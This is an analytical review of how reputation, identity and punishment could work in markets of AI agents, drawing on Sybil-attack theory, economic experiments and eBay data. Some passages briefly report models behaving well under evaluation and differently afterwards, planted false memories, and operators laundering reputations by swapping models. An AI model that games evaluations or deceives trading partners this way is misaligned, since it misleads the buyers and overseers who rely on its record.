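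Douceur concludes that a market without an authority can keep out false names only if participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and each newcomer is vouched for by more participants than there are dishonest ones. The model otherwise favours defenders, since it assumes that every message arrives and attackers cannot jam the network. Unequal resources alone would prevent an agent market from meeting these conditions, because a hobbyist's laptop and a company's data centre may both sell files there.

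The result concerns whether an attacker *can* create false names, not whether doing so is profitable. A puzzle that costs 6.67 in electricity would deter the freight seller from whitewashing just as well as an entry fee of 6.67, but the electricity would be wasted, whereas the registry could spend the fee.

Douceur points out that systems that identify machines by their internet addresses depend on whoever hands out the addresses, an authority that is easy to overlook. A registry that treats each web domain as a separate seller similarly depends on domain registrars, which will sell one customer as many domains as it wants.

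According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted body is the only remedy that could eliminate Sybil attacks. But someone must ensure that each party gets only one certificate, which in practice requires a manual or in-person check.

A certifier doesn't need to know which trader uses which name. Friedman and Resnick describe a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier based on a blind signature, which works like a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The trader puts a new name inside and signs the outside with its real one. The certifier checks that this trader has never applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the new name. The trader then has a certified name that the certifier has never seen. Each trader gets only one per market, so it can't escape a bad record by changing names, and honest newcomers no longer suffer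 from the suspicion that they might be returning cheats.

For agents, the certificate would have to belong to a person or company, since an operator can make new agents at will. All of an operator's agents would then share one record. People could still lend or sell their certificates. Friedman and Resnick expect most people to be very reluctant to do this, which seems optimistic if the person buying the certificate only wants to sell freight data.

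### Scores that cannot tell copies apart

A market that cannot keep out false names might still try to compute reputation scores that false names don't affect. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that this is impossible for a large class of scores.

A reputation function takes the record of who endorsed whom, and how strongly, and gives each agent a score. It is *symmetric* if the scores depend only on the pattern of endorsements, not on which agent is which. The number of good reviews and the average rating are both symmetric. So is PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives an endorsement more weight if the endorser has many endorsements. A function is *Sybil-proof* if no agent can create extra identities to bring one of its identities level with an agent that used to score higher. The theorem is that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof,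 except trivial ones that give every agent the same score.

The proof uses a copy of the whole market. Suppose seller V has 200 endorsements and seller W has three, so V scores higher. W's operator registers a duplicate of every agent in the market, including V, and has the duplicates endorse each other exactly as the originals do. The record now consists of two identical halves, and swapping them leaves the pattern of endorsements unchanged. A symmetric function must therefore give V and its duplicate the same score. W's operator now has a seller rated as highly as V without having sold anything.

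An attacker would not need to copy a whole market in practice. Loiseau's (2016) *Network Economics* lecture slides give a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function is safe even if each attacker may add only one identity. The theorem does not measure how much an attacker would gain from a particular score, or at what cost. Measurements of live registries, covered in a later section, suggest that the gain is often large and the cost very low.

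### Trust that starts from a known party

The proof relies on symmetry, so it doesn't apply to a function that treats some agent differently from the start. If scores measure how much reason a particular buyer, or a few trusted parties, have to trust each seller, an attacker can copy everyone except that buyer or those trusted parties. The duplicate half of the market then gets no trust unless someone in the real half endorses one of the duplicates.

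Calculating trust from one user's starting point isn't enough by itself to stop attacks that use false identities. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a version of PageRank that starts from one user. The attacker creates one false identity and adds heavily weighted links in both directions between it and their own identity, so that trust which reaches the pair keeps circulating between them. To prevent this, each link needs a limit on how much trust it can carry.

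*Maximum flow* limits how much a seller can gain from fake endorsements. It treats trust like water in pipes, and a seller's score is the most that can flow from the starting point to the seller at once. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) gives an example for agent payments. Two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from honest agents to a dishonest operator's agents. The operator can create any number of names and have them endorse each other for 1,000 apiece, but no more than 20, the price of two files in the file trade, can flow in from outside.

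The limit applies to each false name separately, a gap that Stannat and colleagues point out. If the operator runs a hundred sellers behind those two links, each scores 20. Buyers who look up one seller at a time could entrust 20 to each, or 2,000 in all. Zhang and colleagues close this gap by having every payment reserve capacity on the links it passes through, so all hundred sellers draw on the same 20. A good report from the buyer frees the reserved capacity, and a bad report destroys it.

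A method that protects scores from manipulation does not always protect rankings. Suppose a trusted party gives 10 to seller W and 5 to agent X, and both pass everything on to seller V. Under maximum flow, V scores 15 and W scores 10. If W withdraws its endorsement, V falls to 5 and W ranks above it, without using any false names. Loiseau lists maximum flow as secure for scores but not for ranks. Stannat and colleagues call it secure for both, but the example supports Loiseau. PathRank, which scores agents by their distance from the trusted party, avoids the problem because an agent on the shortest path to a rival already ranks above that rival.

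The drawbacks of this protection fall mostly on newcomers. Even an honest seller scores zero if no trusted party can reach it through the network. AgentValve lets a new seller buy its first link from a trusted party, which amounts to an entry fee. Somebody also has to choose the trusted parties, and Zhang and colleagues assume that these parties are honest. In their tests, losses stayed within the limit even with 10,000 false identities, as the mathematics guarantees, and approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents. That is negligible for a large purchase but substantial for the 50-cent pieces of data that some agents now negotiate over.

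### The case against agent reputation

Even if names were permanent and unique, the agent behind a name could change, leaving it unclear what the name refers to. A reputation score can help buyers *predict* what they will get, as reviews of a refrigerator do even though the refrigerator can't respond to them. It can also *discipline* the seller, who behaves well to keep a good score.

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that language model agents cannot ground either kind of reputation, citing four features of these agents. They compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, since different personalities may act under the one name that holds the score.

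An operator can change an agent's parts while keeping its name, and can copy the agent for almost nothing. Hu and colleagues add that a team of agents may operate behind one name, and that deleting a dishonest agent achieves little if an identical one can replace it within seconds.

An agent's persona is also unstable. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which assigning a persona to a model made its output up to six times as toxic, and another in which models drifted from their trained character during certain long conversations. A model may also behave well during evaluation and differently afterwards.

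An agent's memory can be detached from its model. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while the agent works. Whatever the agent learns on the job sits in its current context or in an external store, which the operator can wipe and an attacker can tamper with. One attack planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate, using only ordinary queries. If an operator tells an agent that its last fraud led to a fine, the agent may write a contrite reply, but it loses that information when the context resets.

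Hu and colleagues check these features against eight conditions that they think every reputation system depends on. The table shows which features undermine which conditions. The last column adds the use of a score that requires each condition.

| Condition | Features that undermine it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The rated party keeps its identity | Changeable parts, free copying | Both |
| Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | Changeable parts, shifting persona | Prediction |
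| The same parties deal repeatedly | Changeable parts, shifting persona | Discipline |
| The rated party and the community remember | Detachable memory, free copying | Community's memory for both, the party's own for discipline |
| Others can observe behaviour | Changeable parts, shifting persona | Both |
| A bad reputation hurts | Detachable memory, free copying | Discipline |
| New identities are expensive | Changeable parts, free copying | Both |
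| Others learn from the punishment | Detachable memory, free copying | Discipline |

Hu and colleagues distinguish three ways an operator can exploit these weaknesses to launder a reputation. In *config-swap laundering*, a seller with 500 good sales replaces its model with a cheaper one that makes up freight prices, and keeps its rating. *Clean-slate laundering* is whitewashing with a fresh copy of the same agent. In *fork laundering*, somebody imitates a trusted agent, for instance by training a new model on its answers, then modifies the imitation and benefits from its resemblance to the original.

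Of these, fork laundering probably matters least in a market that keeps records. The imitation may sound like the trusted seller, but it has a new name and no sales. It deceives only buyers who judge a seller by its manner or the brand of its underlying model instead of checking its sales record.

Hu and colleagues also draw stronger conclusions from two theorems than the theorems support. They cite Friedman and Resnick for the claim that cooperation "collapses" when names are free, but Friedman and Resnick proved that newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they build a reputation. They also conclude from Cheng and Friedman's theorem that no Sybil-proof reputation function can exist for agents, but the theorem covers only symmetric functions, and flow-based scores are not symmetric.

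### When a score still predicts

Changeable parts are a serious concern when using ratings to predict an agent's behavior, but how serious depends on how often operators make harmful changes. Suppose that well-rated sellers deliver good files 95% of the time when nobody has tampered with them. Buyers of the freight file break even when five in seven sales are honest. Buying from a well-rated seller is then worthwhile until nearly one in four of those sellers has switched to a configuration that always cheats. Hu and colleagues call an agent's score "systematically misleading" rather than just noisy, but they don't estimate how common such switches are.

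An average would understate the danger in one respect, because operators choose when to switch, and a dishonest one would wait for the most valuable order. Hu and colleagues describe how an agent could build a record within hours through many tiny sales and then exploit it in a single large one. A buyer about to spend 1,000 would do well to give little weight to a thousand sales at 0.50.

However, fixed weights also make an agent easier to predict. A model that learns nothing from its sales tends to treat the next buyer as it treated the last, provided that nobody changes the rest of the agent. Hu and colleagues note that models that kept learning would be harder to predict. So the fixed weights that make an agent hard to discipline also make it more like a product, and buyers routinely rate products successfully. Hu and colleagues respond that products are physically stable and have manufacturers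 who are liable for defects, whereas an operator can change an agent without anyone noticing.

A registry could make such changes visible. Hu and colleagues propose cryptographically tying an agent's name to its configuration, so that any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the score. They acknowledge that it is unclear how fine-grained this should be. An agent that remembers its customers changes with every sale, so a strict rule would keep resetting its score. But ignoring changes to memory would let an attacker plant false prices there without triggering a new evaluation.

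### Whom a sanction can discipline

Hu and colleagues' argument about discipline is strong if the agent itself must respond to the sanction, and in one of the simulations described later, sanctions did leave an offending agent's behaviour unchanged. But the seller in the game theory is whoever compares 10 with 4 and decides whether to deliver. An operator can do that even if the agent keeps no memory from one day to the next. If the operator is also the one who swaps the model, a sanction can make the swap unprofitable.

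Hu and colleagues accept that sanctioning operators works today, when most agents run on services with identifiable customers. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the end of the chain may take the blame for something they could neither foresee nor control. In the extreme case, an agent has no operator at all, for example because it was abandoned and is still running, or because it controls its own wallet and pays for its own computing. Hu and colleagues argue that the web is moving toward such agents. If they are right, sanctioning operators is a temporary solution, but their argument is a forecast about who or what will control agents, not a consequence of how language models work.

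Even an agent with no operator may be vulnerable to losing business. If it has to earn the money for its own computing, it will eventually shut down when buyers avoid it, whether or not it understands why. This removes a cheating agent but doesn't deter cheating, and it works only if no one is paying to run copies of the agent.

Companies are a harder case for the argument because they have no bodies but still work to protect their reputations. Hu and colleagues reply that human beings stand behind every company: shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. This seems true, but it weakens their argument, because the rated party then doesn't need to suffer or remember as long as someone who controls it does. A company can also change its staff, suppliers and strategy while keeping its name. An agent whose operator stands to lose money meets the same test,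 so the rated party doesn't need a body if someone behind it has something to lose.

Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could make Sybil attacks unprofitable, but object that this replaces reputation with "economic regulation" and leaves the other three features of agents as they were. A buyer who wants the freight file probably won't care whether the mechanism counts as reputation or regulation. The objection about the other features is only partly right. A seller that sends an empty file forfeits 6.67 next period whichever model sent it, so the deposit also applies to deliberate config-swaps. It also gives the operator a reason to protect the agent's memory from attackers. But buyers can't tell from the deposit whether the next file will be any good.

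Deposits again require someone to judge who misbehaved. Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees to forfeitable bonds for this reason, since everyone pays the fee regardless of conduct. Deposits also become less reliable when one of them backs several promises at once. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* studies blockchain systems where participants pledge the same deposit to several services, and proves that no rule for confiscating it can prevent both attacks by a single false identity and attacks by several together. Similar problems might arise if a seller pledged one deposit to several registries, though the theorem does not directly cover that case. A later section discusses how deposit schemes for agents work in practice.

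In 2026, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed a legal solution, the "algorithmic corporation". As Hu and colleagues describe it, this would be a company that people own and AI systems run, and it could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Human ownership is meant to let courts connect the AI's actions to a person. Because the company would also control resources, including the computing power it runs on, Arbel and his co-authors expect competition to favour companies that organise themselves into lasting entities with coherent goals. They expect such companies to respond to legal penalties much as ordinary firms do.

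Hu and colleagues welcome the idea as a complement to their own, but say that it rearranges liability without making the agent itself accountable for its reputation. Rearranging liability may be enough to discipline sellers, though. The company would hold the rating and pay the fines, and changing the model would be an internal matter, like hiring a new manager. But it is still untested whether competition will produce coherent companies, and the cost of a new name still matters. If anyone can set up an algorithmic corporation for less than 6.67 and leave it without assets, a seller could cheat one buyer per company, let each company go bankrupt and found the next.

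## Experiments on people who punish for others

Even when a sanction can reach the operator behind a dishonest seller, somebody has to impose it. According to game theory, bystanders have little reason to do so, since each can leave the expense to the others. But economists and psychologists have run many experiments in which an outsider can give up money to punish somebody who treated a stranger unfairly, and people often do. These experiments are the main evidence that bystanders will enforce a norm at their own expense.

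### An observer with money to spend

Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third Party Punishment and Social Norms*, added an outside observer to two standard games. The players were students in Zurich who played for real money and never learned who the others were. In the *dictator game*, one player, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum with a recipient, who has to accept the split. The dictator had 100 points and could transfer up to 50 of them to the recipient, who had none. The observer had 50 points and could spend them to punish the dictator, who lost 3 points for each point spent. Everyone played only once, so an observer who cared only about money would never punish.

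About 60% of the 22 observers punished at each transfer below an equal split. The observers spent an average of 14 points punishing a dictator who gave nothing, which took 42 points from that dictator. They spent less as the gift grew, and almost nothing on dictators who gave half. A dictator who kept everything could still expect to end up with 58 points, slightly more than the roughly 50 left to one who shared equally. In terms of the deterrence condition for the file trade, the gain from the breach was 50 and the expected sanction was 42.

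The second game was a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players had 10 points and could keep them or hand them to the other, in which case the experimenters tripled them. If both handed them over, each got 30, and if both kept them, each had 10. A player who kept the points while the other handed theirs over got 40. Of the 24 observers, 11 punished a player who did this, but only about a fifth punished when both players had kept their points. The observers seem to have enforced a norm of cooperating with people who cooperate. Bystanders to the file trade would likewise need to know what both sides had done to tell a justified refusal from a breach.

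Fehr and Fischbacher then compared how outsiders and victims punish, by letting players punish either their own partner or a player in another group. The table shows how players treated defectors, the players who kept their points. The first two rows cover only defectors whose partner had cooperated.

| Who could punish | Share who punished | Average loss for the defector | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
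| An observer outside the game | 46% | 10.1 | 10 |
| A player from another group | 59% | 9.3 | 10 |
| The defector's own partner | 67% | 25.2 | 10 |

Victims took clearly more points from defectors than they had gained by defecting, while outsiders took about as many as they had gained. But cooperators also lost a few points to punishment, so defectors still finished ahead of them, by 0.2 points in the first row and 2.4 in the second. The dictator game gave a similar result. For every 10 points a dictator withheld, recipients took 13.6 from their own dictator, and outsiders took 6.2 from a dictator paired with someone else.

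Fehr and Fischbacher infer that enforcing a norm takes more than one outsider, and they expect that several are often present in real life. Their games cannot confirm this, because each offender faced a single outsider who knew that nobody else would act. If two observers each spent 14 points punishing a selfish dictator, the dictator would lose 84 points and end up worse off for being selfish. But if each observer spent half as much because the other was there, the dictator would still lose only 42.

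### Punishers who share the loss

*Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) uses a *public goods game*, in which the punishers belong to the offender's own group. In the usual version, each of four players has 20 tokens, and every token put into a common pot earns each member 0.4 tokens. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32, but a free rider who keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything ends up with 44. The players then see who contributed what, and each can spend a token to take three from another member.

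Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups after every round, so a punisher would never meet the same free rider again. If punishment made a free rider more generous, only other players would benefit. Players still punished, mostly free riders, and the threat of punishment alone raised average contributions from slightly over half of the tokens to almost 60%.

A free rider who withholds 20 tokens costs every other member 8, so these punishers had been harmed themselves, unlike Fehr and Fischbacher's observers. An agent market contains both kinds of bystander. Agents that regularly buy freight data from the same seller are like group members, because the seller may have cheated them too or may do so soon. An auditor, or an agent that buys something else, is closer to the outside observer, and the Zurich results suggest that its punishment would be weaker.

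### The same rules in different societies

Most early participants were students in rich countries. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reports a study of 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents, including herders in Kenya, foragers in Tanzania and wage workers in Accra. The study included the dictator game with an observer, in which the stake was a day's local wage. The observer received half as much and could give up a fifth of that to take 30% of the stake from the dictator.

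In every population, observers punished less often as the gift approached half. Overall, two-thirds were willing to punish a dictator who gave nothing, but the share ranged from about 28% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania to more than 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. Age, sex, education, income and wealth explained little of the difference between populations. In *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich also report that students in Atlanta were substantially more willing to punish than villagers in Fiji.

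The populations that punished more also gave more in a version of the dictator game without an observer. But the punishment was too small to make selfishness unprofitable. With a stake of 100, a dictator who gave nothing and was certain to lose 30 would still keep 70, compared with 50 from an equal split. Henrich and colleagues say the correlation is consistent with theories in which punishment and generosity evolve together. The correlation doesn't show that adding punishers to a market would make the traders honest.

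People also punish those who behave well. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, with and without punishment. Groups stayed together for ten rounds. In some cities, players punished almost only those who had paid in less than they had. In others, they punished people who had matched or exceeded their own contribution about as harshly as they punished free riders. Herrmann and colleagues call punishing such contributors *antisocial punishment*.

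Antisocial punishment largely determined whether the option to punish did any good. These are the average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in five of the cities:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no statistically significant difference in the other five. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions (correlation −0.90). One likely motive is revenge, since players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round punished more antisocially in the next. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. Students in 16 cities are a narrow sample, and the correlations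 do not establish causes. Still, Herrmann and colleagues plausibly conclude that informal punishment works better alongside good courts and cannot replace them.

An agent market could have the same problem, since operators in many countries would use the same tools to rate and report one another. A seller with a bad product might use them against honest rivals. Results differed between Boston and Athens even though the rules of the game were identical, so a punishment tool that works in a pilot among cooperative operators may fail when the market opens to others.

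### Retaliation

In most of these games, offenders can't find out who punished them. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) removed this protection. According to *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement* (Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair, 2007), each player in that experiment learned after the first round of sanctions how much every other group member had punished them, and could then punish only those who had done so.

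When punished players could retaliate, cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. These groups earned less than groups that could not punish, because players wasted money on feuds. Nikiforakis observed the decline in cooperation both in groups that stayed together and among strangers, so retaliation did not depend on expecting to meet the punisher again.

In the second stage of this design, players can punish only to take revenge, which may exaggerate the problem. Engelmann and Nikiforakis later gave players much more freedom over whom to punish and when. When nobody could retaliate, groups with punishment earned more than groups without it, as in earlier studies. When players could retaliate, Engelmann and Nikiforakis found no evidence that groups' earnings rose over time relative to those of groups without punishment.

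An agent that signs a bad review also risks retaliation. The seller can post a bad review in return, raise its price or refuse the next order. Hiding the reviewer's name would prevent this, but would make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a false review. A platform or auditor that imposes the sanction in its own name protects the buyer who complained, unless the seller can work out who that was. A seller making 50-cent sales to a handful of customers could often identify the buyer.

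### Punishing to look trustworthy

Fehr and Fischbacher's questionnaires suggest that anger at the offender is the immediate motive for paying to punish, though the researchers warn that their data do not prove it. Anger may exist because it benefits the person who acts on it. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) tested the idea that third-party punishment comes from a psychology for defending one's own interests. On this account, people who see someone mistreat a stranger expect the same treatment themselves, and they punish to deter it.

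Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, propose that punishers also earn a reputation for being trustworthy. In their model, some people do best by being trustworthy and others by exploiting whoever trusts them, and observers can't directly see which type a person is. Trustworthy people more often lose little by punishing. They gain more from deterring harm to others, for instance because victims reciprocate, and their many partners help protect them against retaliation. Punishing is therefore evidence of trustworthiness, and observers can use it to choose partners.

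The file trade shows how strong that evidence has to be. Suppose half of 100 sellers are honest. A buyer gains 4 from an honest seller and loses 10 to a dishonest one, so buying at random loses 3 on average. If 40% of the honest sellers and 10% of the dishonest ones punish cheats, there are 20 honest punishers and 5 dishonest ones. Buying only from punishers gains 1.2 per trade on average, while buying from the rest loses 4.4. With these payoffs, buying from punishers is profitable on average as long as honest sellers are more than 2.5 times as likely as dishonest ones to punish.

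Jordan and colleagues tested the idea online with about 1,200 pairs of people. One member of each pair, the signaller, first played with strangers. Depending on the condition, the signaller could punish someone who had refused to share money, could share money themselves, or could do both in separate games. The other member, the chooser, then decided how much money to entrust to the signaller based on what the signaller had done. The experimenters tripled this money, and the signaller decided how much to return.

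| | Punishing, when it was the only signal | Punishing, when helping was possible too | Helping, when it was the only signal | Helping, when punishing was possible too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signallers who did it | 41% | 30% | 81% | 82% |
| Extra money entrusted to them (percentage points) | 16 | 4 | 39 | 37 |
| Extra money they returned (percentage points) | 8 | −0.3 | 25 | 22 |

When punishing was the only signal, choosers trusted punishers more, and punishers did give back more. When choosers could also see whether the signaller had helped, punishment hardly mattered to them, and it no longer predicted how much the signaller gave back. Helping remained a strong signal in both cases.

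*Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* also reports, from 24 studies with 21,296 participants, that people who compensated victims gained more appeal as potential partners than people who punished offenders. Even participants who preferred to punish wanted partners who compensate. However, Li and colleagues found that people delegate to punishers more often than to helpers, and suggest the reason is that a known punisher may deter others from cheating. A reputation for punishing would therefore suit an auditor or a platform better than an ordinary trader.

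In this account, punishment is informative because it burdens dishonest punishers more than honest ones, which may not be true of agents. An operator can instruct a dishonest agent to denounce cheats as often as an honest one does. The operator can also register a second agent to act as the cheat, so that any fine the first agent persuades the victim to accept stays within the same business. Buyers would probably learn more from a long record of completed sales, which is like the record of helping in the experiment, than from a record of accusations, though operators can also use false identities to fake sales.

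### Punishment outside the laboratory

An observer in these experiments has some money, sees an offender, and can do little except spend the money on punishment. Some participants may punish because the design seems to invite it or because they think somebody is judging them. Robert Kurzban, Peter DeScioli and Erin O'Brien found in 2007 that third parties punished more when others would know about it, even if the experimenter was the only audience.

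Eric Pedersen, William McAuliffe and Michael McCullough tried to remove such cues in five experiments published in 2018. A stranger insulted either the participant or somebody else while the participant watched, and the participant could later harm the person responsible. Participants who were insulted became angry and punished, while those who saw a stranger insulted felt some anger but generally did not punish. Only one experiment found any punishment on a stranger's behalf. An insult is a milder offence than theft, so people might do more about fraud, but these results make it risky to assume that 60% of bystanders would act without being prompted.

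Jordan and colleagues' account is consistent with this evidence. People who punish partly to appear trustworthy should punish less when nobody is watching, but a habit learned in public could still carry over into anonymous games. A market that relies on volunteers to punish would then have to make punishment visible. But Nikiforakis's experiments suggest that visibility also invites retaliation, which reduces punishment.

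Results from field experiments fall between these positions. Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis had actors break everyday norms in the Athens subway, for instance by littering, and reported in 2012 that some passengers rebuked them but most did not. In later experiments in Germany with Bettina Rockenbach, bystanders also punished litterers indirectly, by refusing to help them afterwards. Fewer bystanders confronted the litterer when they had the chance to refuse help. More serious violations did not bring more punishment, apparently because people were more afraid of how a worse offender would react.

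Refusing help resembles refusing to trade, which supports the game theorists' emphasis on ostracism as a sanction that places little burden on the punisher. The result on severity is more worrying for a market, because larger thefts need larger sanctions to deter them. Volunteers who react equally to small and large thefts would deter only the small ones.

The philosopher Francesco Guala raised a broader objection in 2012. He argued that ethnographers rarely describe people in small societies punishing others at their own expense, as subjects do in laboratories. In his view, experiments show that people can punish this way, but not that cooperation outside the laboratory depends on it. He held that communities mostly rely on less burdensome or more organised responses, such as gossip, mediation and compensation.

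In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,961 passages from ethnographies of 60 largely nonindustrial societies, with at least two people reading each passage. They found third-party punishment in about 94% of the societies and punishment by the victim in about 67%. The passages came from a search for topics such as offences, sanctions and justice, so the figures do not show how many offences went unpunished. Ethnographers may also have recorded public punishments more often than private ones.

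In early results from a follow-up study of 1,176 passages about punishment on behalf of the whole community, about 38% described formal institutions, such as courts, and 27% described punishment without them. Mbuti camps in the Congo Basin, for example, punished offenders with ridicule, ostracism and occasionally force. Among the Saramaka of Suriname, a husband whose wife had committed adultery could go to her lineage, which might authorise a beating, help him get a payment, or do nothing.

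In these cases, a group usually decides on or approves the punishment, whereas the laboratory observer acts alone. Garfield and colleagues note that their findings therefore fit poorly with theories in which individuals punish on their own initiative. They also can't tell whether punishing left the punishers worse off, so their work does not refute Guala's main point. The ethnographic record supports third-party enforcement by organised groups much better than enforcement by lone volunteers. An agent market would resemble the ethnographic cases more closely if a platform or traders' association heard complaints and acted for its members than if any agent could fine any other.

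### What the experimenters provide

An agent market would also have to solve several problems that experimenters solve in the laboratory, including how to tell who cheated. Fehr and Fischbacher's observers knew exactly what the dictator gave, because the experimenters controlled the money. A bystander to the file trade sees only a payment and perhaps a complaint. Suppose that one seller in ten cheats, and that a test of the files is right 90% of the time about both good and bad ones. Of 100 sellers, the test correctly flags 9 of the 10 cheats and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 honest sellers, so a bystander who punishes every flagged seller punishes an innocent one half the time. These errors could cause the damage that Herrmann and colleagues saw when punishment fell on cooperators, even if no bystander had antisocial motives.

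Players also knew that the punishment would reach the person who had made the decision. That person could not leave and return under a new name with a fresh 100 points, or blame a faulty model that a supplier had since replaced. The experimenters kept players' names secret but always knew whose account to reduce.

The punishment also always took effect. When an observer spent 1 point, the experimenters took 3 from the offender, who could not refuse or hide the money. In experiments that vary the deduction from 1 to 4 points per point spent, contributions rise with the ratio, so a sanction's effectiveness depends on how much the offender loses as well as on people's willingness to punish. In an open marketplace, a buyer's agent that spends money to report a seller has no guarantee that the seller will lose anything. Even if language models punish as readily as people do in the same games,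 the market still needs somebody with the power to take the offender's money.

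## Evidence from online marketplaces and auditors

A buyer on eBay or Amazon can punish a dishonest seller without spending money, by leaving a bad rating. The seller loses money if later buyers notice the rating and pay less or go elsewhere. Online marketplaces have worked this way since the 1990s, and researchers have measured how well ratings work and how they fail.

### What a good record is worth

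Early studies of eBay compared sellers with different ratings, which made it hard to tell whether buyers paid more for the rating itself or for better photographs, quicker replies and better goods. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) removed the other differences between sellers by having one dealer sell under several names.

The dealer, co-author John Swanson, sold vintage postcards and had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He assembled 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. From each pair, he sold one lot, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new names with no record. Starting prices and service were the same for both, and he listed the two lots in different weeks so that buyers would not notice the match.

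In the 198 usable pairs, the established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names 56%. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name, or $1.23 on a typical lot. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% less to 19% more. Part of the premium may come from buyers' personal experience, because Swanson's past customers accounted for 24% of the bidding on the established name's lots and 11% on the others.

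An 8.1% premium on the freight file is worth 0.81 per sale. With *d* at 0.9, a seller who cheats once for an extra 6 loses overall only if it then goes without the premium for at least 17 sales. Losing the premium for that long could deter a seller who plans to stay in the marketplace, if buyers react to a bad rating.

In a second experiment, buyers didn't seem to penalize new sellers for complaints. The researchers bought lots from three of the new seller names and left one or two complaints about each. Swanson then offered 35 more matched pairs, selling 16 lots under names with clean records and 14 under names with complaints. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the total score beside the listing and never opened the comments. Buyers who ignored complaints missed useful information. In eBay data from 1999,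 sellers with short records and one earlier negative or neutral rating had trouble with 2.5% of their sales, compared with 0.7% for sellers with short, clean records.

A software buyer can read a seller's whole history before every purchase, so this weakness should mostly disappear. The history may not need to be long, either. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) fit a model to eBay data and find that 25 transactions are enough to predict a seller's type correctly with over 95% probability. If the seller is an agent, those 25 sales would have to come from the same configuration that handles the next sale.

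### Fear of retaliation

Buyers and sellers on eBay originally rated each other, and each rating appeared immediately. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 transactions under this system. When both sides complained, the buyer complained first in more than 85% of cases, and sellers who complained in response typically did so within a day.

Such exchanges made up less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left a rating. The greater harm came from buyers who stayed silent because they expected retaliation. Sellers received negative ratings about 1% of the time, but Dellarocas and Wood, cited by Bolton and colleagues, inferred from the pattern of missing ratings that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of transactions. On MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, neither side could see the other's rating before leaving its own, and 18.7%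 of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn, compared with 1.4% in the United States. Brazil may differ in other ways, such as its postal service, so Bolton and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment.

In the experiment, 192 students bought and sold for 60 rounds. Sellers chose the quality of the good after the buyer had committed to pay, much like the seller of the freight file. The groups used three rating systems: open ratings as on eBay, ratings that stayed hidden until both sides had finished rating, and open ratings plus a score that only buyers could give and that sellers did not see before rating the buyer.

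| System | Buyers who left ratings | Sellers who left ratings | Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | Gain in market efficiency over open ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 80% | 60% | about 50% | – |
| Hidden until both finish | 68% | 34% | about 80% | 16% (not statistically significant) |
| Open, plus a buyers-only score | 77% | 57% | about 80% | 27% |

Both alternatives made a good score more informative, but hiding ratings also led people to leave fewer. Some eBay ratings were a kind of thank-you, and traders who couldn't see that they had received one were less inclined to return it.

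In 2007 eBay added anonymous scores that only buyers could leave. About 15% of buyers who gave a seller the lowest anonymous score still left a positive public rating. Sellers retaliated against 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 47% of those who also complained publicly, so buyers had reason to keep their complaints anonymous.

A year later eBay barred sellers from leaving negative ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, used the anonymous scores to test whether sellers behaved differently once buyers could complain without retaliation. The average score rose by 0.06 from 4.71 stars, about a fifth of the distance to a perfect 5. Sellers with below-median scores improved by 0.09 and the others by 0.03, although some of the low scorers' extra gain may be chance, since unusually bad scores tend to recover. Sellers did not leave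 eBay at a higher rate. Klein and colleagues conclude that poor sellers were able to do better and did so when complaints became more likely. They had no comparison group that kept the old rule, but scores were nearly flat before the change and began to rise immediately after it.

The rule change would work equally well for agents, which could otherwise retaliate automatically and within seconds. Anonymity is harder to copy because a registry on a public blockchain usually shows which address left each rating, whereas eBay shows buyers' scores only as an average of ten or more.

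### Kind ratings and silent buyers

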